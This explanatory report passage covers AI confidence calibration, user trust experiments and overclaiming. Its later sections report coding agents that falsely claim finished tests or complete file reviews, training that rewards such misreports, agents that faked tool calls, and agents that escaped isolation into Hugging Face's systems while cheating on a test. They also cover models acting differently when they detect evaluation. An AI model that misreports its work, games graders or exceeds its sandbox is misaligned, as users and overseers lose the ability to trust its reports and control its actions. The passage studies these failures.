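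A third method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers as it generates text, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, so they usually have to rely on what the model states.

To check calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

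| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | +20 |
| 50% | 40 | 28 | 70% | −20 |
| All (average 74%) | 100 | 70 | 70% | +4 |

Three measures summarise such a table:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

expected calibration error = average size of the gap in each group, ignoring its sign and weighted by the number of answers

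Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The overconfidence in this example is only four points because the two errors nearly cancel out. The expected calibration error, 20 points, better describes what a user would experience. The Brier score is 0.25, the same as if every answer had been assigned 50% confidence. Assigning 70% to every answer would have lowered the score to 0.21 and removed the calibration error, but users couldn't have told which answers to check. A useful model also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

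### How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy

The largest recent gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It then tried to settle them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already settled or unclear. For the other 87, the model's stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%.

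| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, but the model's own figures implied that about 54 would be settled. Part of the gap may come from how the model made the list. It left out every conjecture to which it gave less than 50%, so the list contained the estimates that were too high but few of those that were too low. Even a model whose estimates were right on average would look overconfident on such a list.

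The model's confidence ratings still helped rank the problems. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could therefore use the ratings to decide what to try first, while expecting most attempts to fail.

On more ordinary questions, some models are now underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions about spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 34 points. Its Brier score of 0.367 was almost twice as bad as the 0.19 a model would get by guessing at random and always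 stating 25% confidence. It was one of the newest models in the test, so users cannot assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

Older measurements showed more consistent overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that their guess was within a given number of years. On average, they overestimated the chance of being within one year (34%, when the true chance was 10%) and underestimated the chance of being within 20 years (81%, when the true chance was 92%).

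People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A model's confidence is therefore most inflated on hard questions, where users most need a warning. The pattern also makes a uniform correction unreliable, because subtracting the average excess of nine points from every figure would leave confidence about 16 points too high on the one-year guesses and more than 20 points too low on the 20-year ones.

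The five reasoning models in that study, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the age task. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and they were right 54.2% of the time. The six other models averaged 66.5% confidence and were right 52.8% of the time.

Some of the excess confidence comes from how developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant by tuning it to follow instructions. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, this tuning and the chat format together raised the average calibration error from 6 to 22 points, although the models also became more accurate. The models were also surer of an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's, by an average of 18 points when they gave their confidence in percentages and 27 when they gave it in words. Presenting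 the answer as the user's before asking for confidence therefore improved calibration without retraining.

A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but it was nearly unrelated to the confidence they stated. If models do contain this information, developers could reduce this kind of overclaim without first improving the models' knowledge.

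### Five confident mistakes

These measurements show how much models overclaim but not how users react. Dhuliawala and colleagues studied users' reactions with a simulated AI so they could control when it was wrong and how sure it seemed. In their 60-question betting game, participants saw the AI's confidence in each answer, bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was correct, and then found out if it was. The researchers made up the questions because participants in an earlier version had looked up the answers to real ones.

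For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time throughout. Its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so any answer given with more than 55% confidence was correct. Another group saw ten answers of this kind, then five that broke the pattern by being wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more of the first kind.

The group that saw the confident errors bet five cents on average and made correct judgements 78% of the time, compared with seven cents and 89% in the control group. In a separate analysis of how each person's bets changed, the drop was 1.4 cents.

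Instead of the confident errors, a third group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell too, but by less. After the five answers they earned about 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 of people who had seen the confident errors and well below the control group's 5.2. Understated confidence therefore cost people almost as much money as overstated confidence, even though it reduced their trust in the AI less.

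The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of overclaiming from the effect of being wrong. Five wrong answers in a row might lower trust even if the AI had been unsure of all five, and no group was shown that combination. Trust fell in the group that saw underconfident answers, even though all five were right, which is some evidence that misleading confidence matters by itself.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors:

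| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
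| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single confident error did not significantly lower bets. The loss of trust levelled off after five errors, but people who saw nine were much worse at judging the AI's answers for a while. The figures for five errors are also better than the 78% from the main comparison, so the damage to people's judgement is less certain than the damage to their bets.

After five errors, people's judgement recovered, but they still trusted the system less. In the last 20 questions, 90% of their judgements were correct, almost as many as in the control group, yet they bet 1.5 cents less than that group. Beggiato's drivers showed a similar difference between judgement and trust after reading the idealised description of cruise control.

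A rough calculation shows what this caution cost. If people win their bet when they are right and lose it when they are wrong, and bet about the same either way, then:

expected earnings per question = average bet × (2 × share of correct judgements − 1)

For the last 20 questions, this gives 5.7 cents in the control group (6.8 × 0.84) and 4.2 cents after five errors (5.3 × 0.80). If people who had seen five errors had bet as much as the control group, they would have earned 5.4 cents with the same judgement. About four fifths of their shortfall therefore came from betting too little on judgements that were usually right.

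Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether this caution would have lasted until the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues also note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between them may weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust.

The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. In another version, the questions covered trivia and mathematics, and the AI made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the loss carried over. Biswas and colleagues found a smaller carry-over between tasks, about 0.3, but they measured estimates of accuracy rather than bets.

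Past experience with the AI also changed how people read the same confidence level. When the researchers predicted each bet from the AI's current confidence alone, they were off by 2.9 cents on average. Adding the person's history with the AI reduced the error to 2.0 cents.

### When people do not notice the exaggeration

Participants in that experiment learned the truth after every answer. Without such feedback, an overconfident AI can keep people's trust. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants tried to recognise cities from photographs and never learned which answers were right. They trusted the AI about equally whether its confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and few noticed a difference.

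Their results suffered anyway. When the AI's confidence was accurate, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was 7.2 points when its confidence was overstated and 6.5 when it was understated. Overstated confidence led people to follow more wrong advice, but they rejected correct advice 73% of the time whether the AI's confidence was accurate or overstated.

In the second experiment, a warning and feedback on ten practice photographs helped most people notice the AI's overconfidence. The misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed, at 8.0 points. People had stopped trusting the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although it was still right 70% of the time.

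The wording of the warning may have contributed. It described an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the gap for the AI in the study was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from that AI's average confidence of 80% would expect only 60% accuracy. But participants also saw the AI's true score after the practice photographs, so they had the information to avoid this mistake.

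People who were warned that the underconfident AI was more accurate than its stated confidence trusted its answers less. They rejected 80% of its correct advice, not significantly less than the 83% rejected without the warning. Li and colleagues suggest that people see low confidence as a sign of poor skill in an AI, as they would in a coworker. People may also think less of any system once they learn that one of its numbers is wrong, whether it is too high or too low.

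High confidence is persuasive even when an AI is often wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only 2 points on the seven where the AI was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

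Even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when it is 90% sure, so not every one of those seven puzzles contains an overclaim. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. But the results suggest that people largely took the AI's confidence at face value.

Participants also rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4). Whether the confidence fitted the answer made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer confident answers, training a model on users' ratings may teach it to express more confidence than it should.

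### Can exaggeration help?

A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou was more favourable to exaggeration. As Fregosi and colleagues describe it, people sometimes made better decisions when an AI was made to appear more confident than it was, because people do not interpret probabilities well.

Suppose a person moves only halfway from 50% towards whatever figure an AI states. If the AI honestly states 70%, she will believe 60% and may reject advice she should follow. If it states 90%, the overclaim will offset her scepticism and she will believe 70%, which is correct.

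The benefit depends on her not finding out that the AI exaggerates. If she keeps count and sees that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, she has reason to discount the figures further, and the AI would have to exaggerate more to have the same effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues similarly reply that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how miscalibration affects people over time, so the two sets of results are compatible.

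Time may not be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues' participants did worse with an overconfident AI even though most never noticed the exaggeration. The AI overstated its confidence by about the same amount on average for everyone, whereas a developer who knows how users misread probabilities could adjust each figure to suit them. Such tailored exaggeration might help in a short task, but the maker of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know enough about users' errors to do it.

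### Learning to correct for a biased AI

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour was more common and its confidence in that verdict. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching the animation did not help, and people could succeed only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

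The AI was right half the time, but its confidence was set differently for each of four groups. For the first group, 50% confidence was the best dividing line between right and wrong verdicts. The AI was overconfident for the second group, where the best line was 75%, and underconfident for the third, where it was 25%. For the fourth group the scale was reversed, so the AI was more often right when it was less confident.

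| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people with the overconfident AI did as well as those whose AI had no such bias. The overconfident AI's users accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts at first, but only 19% by the end.

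Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two quantities, how much a person trusts the AI in general and how strongly the person responds to differences in its confidence:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 50% has log-odds of 0, and only baseline trust matters when the AI states 50%. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which means that people at first took "50% sure" to mean right 65% of the time, and later only 13%. Their sensitivity also rose, meaning they learned to pay more attention to the AI's stated confidence, which is more useful than just trusting it less.

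Baseline trust changed faster after the overconfident AI was wrong than after it was right. This resembles the asymmetry between failures and successes in earlier experiments, but here it was probably useful, because a confident mistake is the clearest sign of overconfidence. With the underconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster when the AI was right.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. Of that group, 44% had not learned it by the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem to assume at first that more confidence means more accuracy, and some keep assuming it even when the feedback contradicts it.

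The experiment made learning easier than it usually is. Someone who knew the best cutoff for the AI's confidence could have used it to judge 97% of the verdicts correctly. No cutoff worked that well for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence figures on the conjectures, since it solved only three of eight even in its 80–89% group. The bias in the experiment was also constant, so feedback in all 50 trials supported the same correction. Dhuliawala and colleagues' AI misled people for five questions and then stopped, so they had to guess whether it would mislead them again.

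Experience without feedback may not teach people how much to trust an AI. In Ventura and colleagues' study of an AI that assessed skin lesions, people's trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance over 15 cases. Each set included at least one confident error, but only the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, but users of language models are often in the same position when they ask about something they cannot check.

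The introduction to the AI varied independently of the cases people saw afterwards and mattered far less than those cases did. Whether it showed examples of the AI being confident or unsure made no significant difference. One introduction showed that merely rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's verdict. People who saw it sometimes rated their trust differently from people who had seen no examples, but not consistently.

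Programmers who run a model's code and students who look up the answers get much the same feedback as Li and Steyvers's participants did, and may learn to correct for the model's confidence within a few dozen answers, but patients who ask about a symptom may never find out whether the model was right. Even a well-learned correction fits only the model it was learned on, so a user who has learned to read 80% as 60% would underestimate a later model whose stated confidence is accurate.

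## 2025–2026: agents that misreport their work and companies that overstate results

Users can often check a language model's answer against other sources, but when an AI agent says it ran the tests or read every file, usually only its log can show whether that is true. In 2025, researchers began to measure how often such reports are false. That same year, OpenAI staff announced a mathematical breakthrough that had not happened.

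### How an agent comes to report work it has not done

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often said it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop. When questioned, it tended to defend such claims with further inventions. Transluce suggested that the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning, so it had no basis for accurately explaining how it had reached an answer.

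A model writes its final report the way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. Unless someone adds a check, nothing ensures that the sentence "all tests pass" is true, and the model is likely to write it at the end of a long coding session either way.

Newer agents do have tools, and many of their false reports describe work that is partly real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one session, an agent repairing a database said its change ensured the missing tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had written code to create the tables, but the code discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

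An agent can also test one version of its work and deliver another. *AgentSWE* describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required output in both test cases. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Asking the agent to check its work again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a case in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked, but when the developer tried it, it failed with an error because the database lacked a column. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, Claude Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

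### Why training can reward a false report

Developers train agents on many tasks and reinforce the behaviour that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. If the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of finished work, training can reinforce either.

Suppose that a grader gives 1 point for a finished job and 0.6 points for an honest report that part of it is missing. A false report of completion earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader catches it. On average, the false report earns more whenever:

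1 − chance of being caught > score for an honest partial report

In this example, a false report earns more on average than an honest one unless the grader catches at least 40% of false reports. If the grader catches only 10%, false reports earn an average of 0.9 points. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the points, so an agent can learn to misreport without intending to deceive. Harder tasks increase the incentive because they take more work to finish but no more work to claim as finished. This fits the observation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AIs oversell their work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

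*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3, attributing the model's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still claimed to have completed a file review in 48% of the cases where they had left it incomplete. The rate might have been higher without the new training.

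A second explanation in the same paper is that the training tasks may have been too easy. If a model always finishes the work it reports in training, the training never separates doing a job from saying it is done, and the difference appears only when a job is long or tedious. The paper did not test either explanation.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. The model makes this confession separately from its main answer, and OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty. In the example above, the model would lose no points for admitting the missing work.

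Graders could also read the agent's log instead of relying on its report, but agents may learn to falsify the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been running in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had expected the scorer to read.

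### Is the rate falling?

The laboratories' own figures show a fall in misreporting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) each compare a new model with older ones, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites another comparison from an earlier Anthropic system card.

| False or misleading report | Older model | Newer model | Older rate ÷ newer rate |
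|---|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts the work | Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59%) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (0.18%) | 3 |
| Dishonest summary of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (65.2%) | Claude Fable 5 (4.6%) | 14 |
| Misleading report on a coding task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| No mention that the search tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 10 |

The rates in different rows are not comparable. The first row covers training tasks and counts only clear-cut cases. For its coding test, OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behavior. The improvement in the first row may have slowed, because Anthropic's other recent models had already reached rates between 0.16% and 0.30%.

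Independent researchers have found much higher rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. When agents left files unread, 53% of their reports claimed a complete review and another 27% did not mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Claude Fable 5, which wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the 53 runs it left incomplete.

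The researchers made these jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so the rates do not show how often agents misreport their work in general. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1, so their results cannot confirm or refute the improvement in those models.

The false claims concealed real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their users knew the review was unfinished.

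Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions, counting claims that went further than the evidence but were not necessarily false. When a user caught and challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. The paper also notes that inaccurate reports have grown as a share of the problems users have with coding agents, though this could be because other problems became rarer.

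Some of the fall in laboratory tests may come from models recognising the tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models are more honest when they suspect a test, their reports to ordinary users have improved less than their reports in tests.

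The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably make fewer of the most blatant false reports. Omitted work is harder for users to notice, and it is much less clear that agents have become more open about it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its November 2026 model, still has a section on what to do when the model stops before finishing its work.

### Ten Erdős problems

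Companies can misreport their models' work too. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others.

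Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper solving the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

Weil's wording was close to Sellke's, but it inaccurately called the problems "previously unsolved" instead of using the accurate phrase "listed as open". "Found solutions" was literally true, because GPT-5 had found them in the literature. Someone who did not know how Bloom used the word "open" could hardly have spotted the overclaim.

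Weil deleted the post. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had located existing papers, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the incident embarrassing. Mathematicians including Terence Tao were more interested in what the episode showed about AI's usefulness.

Olson (2025) judged GPT-5 more harshly, writing in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Weil, not GPT-5, had presented the solutions as new, and the model had found papers that even the keeper of the list did not know. A mathematician who relied on the column might have passed up a good tool for searching the literature, which would be a case of disuse caused by someone else's exaggeration.

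### Proofs that a computer can check

A year later, AI was contributing to work on famous open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two results from 2026. One is formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

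A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a small program can check that every step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians who distrust the model, or the company behind it, can run the program themselves. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the announced result, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand.

Such a check would not have prevented the mistake of October 2025, because a proof checker can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new. Even if OpenAI had published formal proofs for all ten Erdős problems, the claim that nobody had solved them before would still have been false.

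Readers can still make a similar mistake. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the models had "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Anthropic claimed only that the models had put a proof into a form that a computer can check. A reader who misses the word "formalized" could think that an AI had solved a famous open problem.

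Nobody seems to have measured whether the Erdős episode made mathematicians slower to believe these later claims. Their reception of the formal proofs would not settle the question, because a mathematician can accept a checked proof without trusting the company behind it, and may take months over a long proof even if she does trust the company. A better test would use claims without a checkable proof. Researchers could show mathematicians the same announcement, attributed either to OpenAI or to a company with no such episode, and ask how likely it is to be true.

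### Right once and right every time

A company can also mislead people with a correct score. Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

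Most of this drop is simple multiplication. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of answering four in a row correctly is:

0.97⁴ = 0.885

Both figures can therefore be true of the same model. A person who reads "97%" may expect one failure in 33 uses, but someone who needs four related answers should expect an error in about one of every seven to nine attempts. An agent that had to get 20 such steps right, and never corrected a mistake, would succeed only 54% of the time.

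Generous scoring can hide much more inconsistency in weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compared how often each of 18 models succeeded at least once in four tries with how often it succeeded all four times. The difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The exam consists of questions chosen so that a failure would be surprising, so it does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But such failures may reduce trust in a model the most. In the experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, people whose aid failed on easy trials also followed it less on difficult ones.

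Scores can also depend on choices that a headline leaves out. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores. One included the older model's answers, which is more useful for judging how well the product works. The other counted every refusal as a failure, which is more useful for learning what Fable 5 itself will do.

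Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores around the model's launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better results. They also complained that OpenAI had not stated how many questions its internal hallucination test contained. Re-running a test can be legitimate, for example to correct a faulty setup, but it also lets a company pick its best result. If a model's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above its usual score.

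### Warnings of danger

A company that calls its model dangerous is also making a claim about what the model can do. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of exaggerating. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

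This does not prove the warning was an overclaim. OpenAI had warned of a possibility, and it released larger versions in stages partly to give people time to prepare. Even when a warning about an unlikely danger is justified, the disaster usually doesn't happen, just as the detector was right about only one alarm in 11. But people who remember only the warning and the uneventful release may well consider the warning a false alarm.

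The warnings of 2026 were far more specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It said that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This capability is a reason for caution, but also a reason for companies to buy the model to test their own defences. The launch did not encourage readers to separate the warning from the selling point. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared at the launch press briefing that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun.

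OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so people did not have to take the warning entirely on trust. By then, some critics were questioning companies' motives more than their models' abilities. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued in June that if a company has the best model and wants AI development to slow down, it should make sure its own staff cannot use that model. Howard assumes the model is capable. In the terms of trust-repair research, he is accusing the company of a lack of integrity, and better evidence that the model is dangerous would not answer that accusation.

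### What developers ask of their models

Both companies have published rules that many of these false reports would violate. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do and about any mistakes it made. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear instead of quietly delivering a worse result. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells models not to mislead users, and to either do their best or indicate where an answer falls short.

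Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If models followed this rule fully, their awareness of tests would not distort the measured rates.

Models do not always follow such rules. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models did. But when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told it to assert something it recognized as false, it complied more often than other recent Claude models if it assessed the harm as low. A business could therefore have the model exaggerate what a product can do, even if the model rarely exaggerates its own work.

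The rules also apply only to what the models write. GPT-5 would have broken OpenAI's honesty rules if it had told a user that it had solved ten previously unsolved problems when it had only found the solutions in published papers, but the Model Spec does not cover a post by one of the company's vice presidents.

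## How people check more capable systems after earlier overclaims

Even a much improved system needs some checking, and an early overclaim can leave its users doing too much or too little of it. The rule for the invoice program assumed that a check always exposes a wrong verdict. People who read through an agent's work miss some of its errors, so the rule needs another term. A check pays when:

d × (1 − p) × L > c

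Here p is the system's reliability, L is the loss an error would cause, d is the chance that a check catches the error, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $100. Checking then saves money on average if the system is right less than 97.5% of the time.

| Loss from an error | Reliability | Average saving from a check | Saving minus cost |
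|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 95% | 4 | +2 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 16 | +14 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 40 | +38 |

At 98% reliability, a user who checks everything because an earlier system disappointed her wastes 0.4 per output. At 95%, a user who skips the checks because he believes an inflated claim loses 2 per output. If an error would cause a loss of 1,000, checking is worthwhile until the system is right 99.75% of the time. People who remain distrustful can therefore end up checking the right amount if they give the new system harder work.

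An unnecessary check wastes at most the time and effort it takes, however reliable the system is, but the loss from skipping a useful check grows with the stakes.

Those stakes seem to be rising. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The average session's estimated value, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If the loss from an error rose in proportion, from 100 to 127, checking a 98% reliable system would go from slightly wasteful to just worthwhile. But the price estimates are coarse, and errors in cheap jobs can still be expensive.

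Checking may also take more work as agents do more between instructions. In those sessions, a novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a user who wants to check the work has to review many choices the agent made.

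### Distrust that outlasts its cause

An early overclaim could affect later checking in three ways. Users may keep distrusting a system after its maker has fixed it, discount honest statements, or check carefully at first and then stop once the new system has worked well for a long time.

The clerk who carried over 0.3 of his disappointment expected his new invoice program to be 85.5% accurate. With the same costs as before, he would check every invoice on which an error would cost more than 17. If the program is actually 98% accurate, only invoices on which an error would cost more than 125 are worth checking, and he wastes time checking those on which it would cost between 17 and 125.

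How much he wastes depends on how fast he learns. If he follows the learning rule that described students' estimates fairly well, with the same illustrative rate of 0.05, his estimate would on average pass 97.5% after about 63 invoices. If an error on any invoice would cost 100, he would have wasted about 25 by then. If old failures keep their weight, as in Guo and Yang's model, his caution could last for hundreds of invoices.

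Checking helps to correct this kind of distrust, because the clerk learns something about the program's accuracy each time he checks it. A clerk who refuses to use the new program learns nothing about it and loses any benefit it could have given him. Lasting distrust may therefore do more harm when people avoid a program than when they check it, and studies of a product's current users leave out the people who avoid it.

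The evidence comes from short laboratory experiments on how people respond to advice that becomes reliable again after errors, and on how trust carries over from one task to another. These experiments did not test whether someone who caught one model overclaiming will check its successor more closely months later, so that claim is an inference.

### Honest statements that users discount

A user who learned that one system's "95%" meant 75% may subtract the same 20 points from the next system's accurate 97% and read it as 77%. Or she may reason that the old system made five times as many errors as its maker admitted, multiply the new system's 3% error rate by five, and read the 97% as 85%. If a check costs $2.50, an accurate 97% justifies one only when an error would cost more than $83. She would instead check whenever an error would cost more than $17 if she read the 97% as 85%, or more than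 $11 if she read it as 77%.

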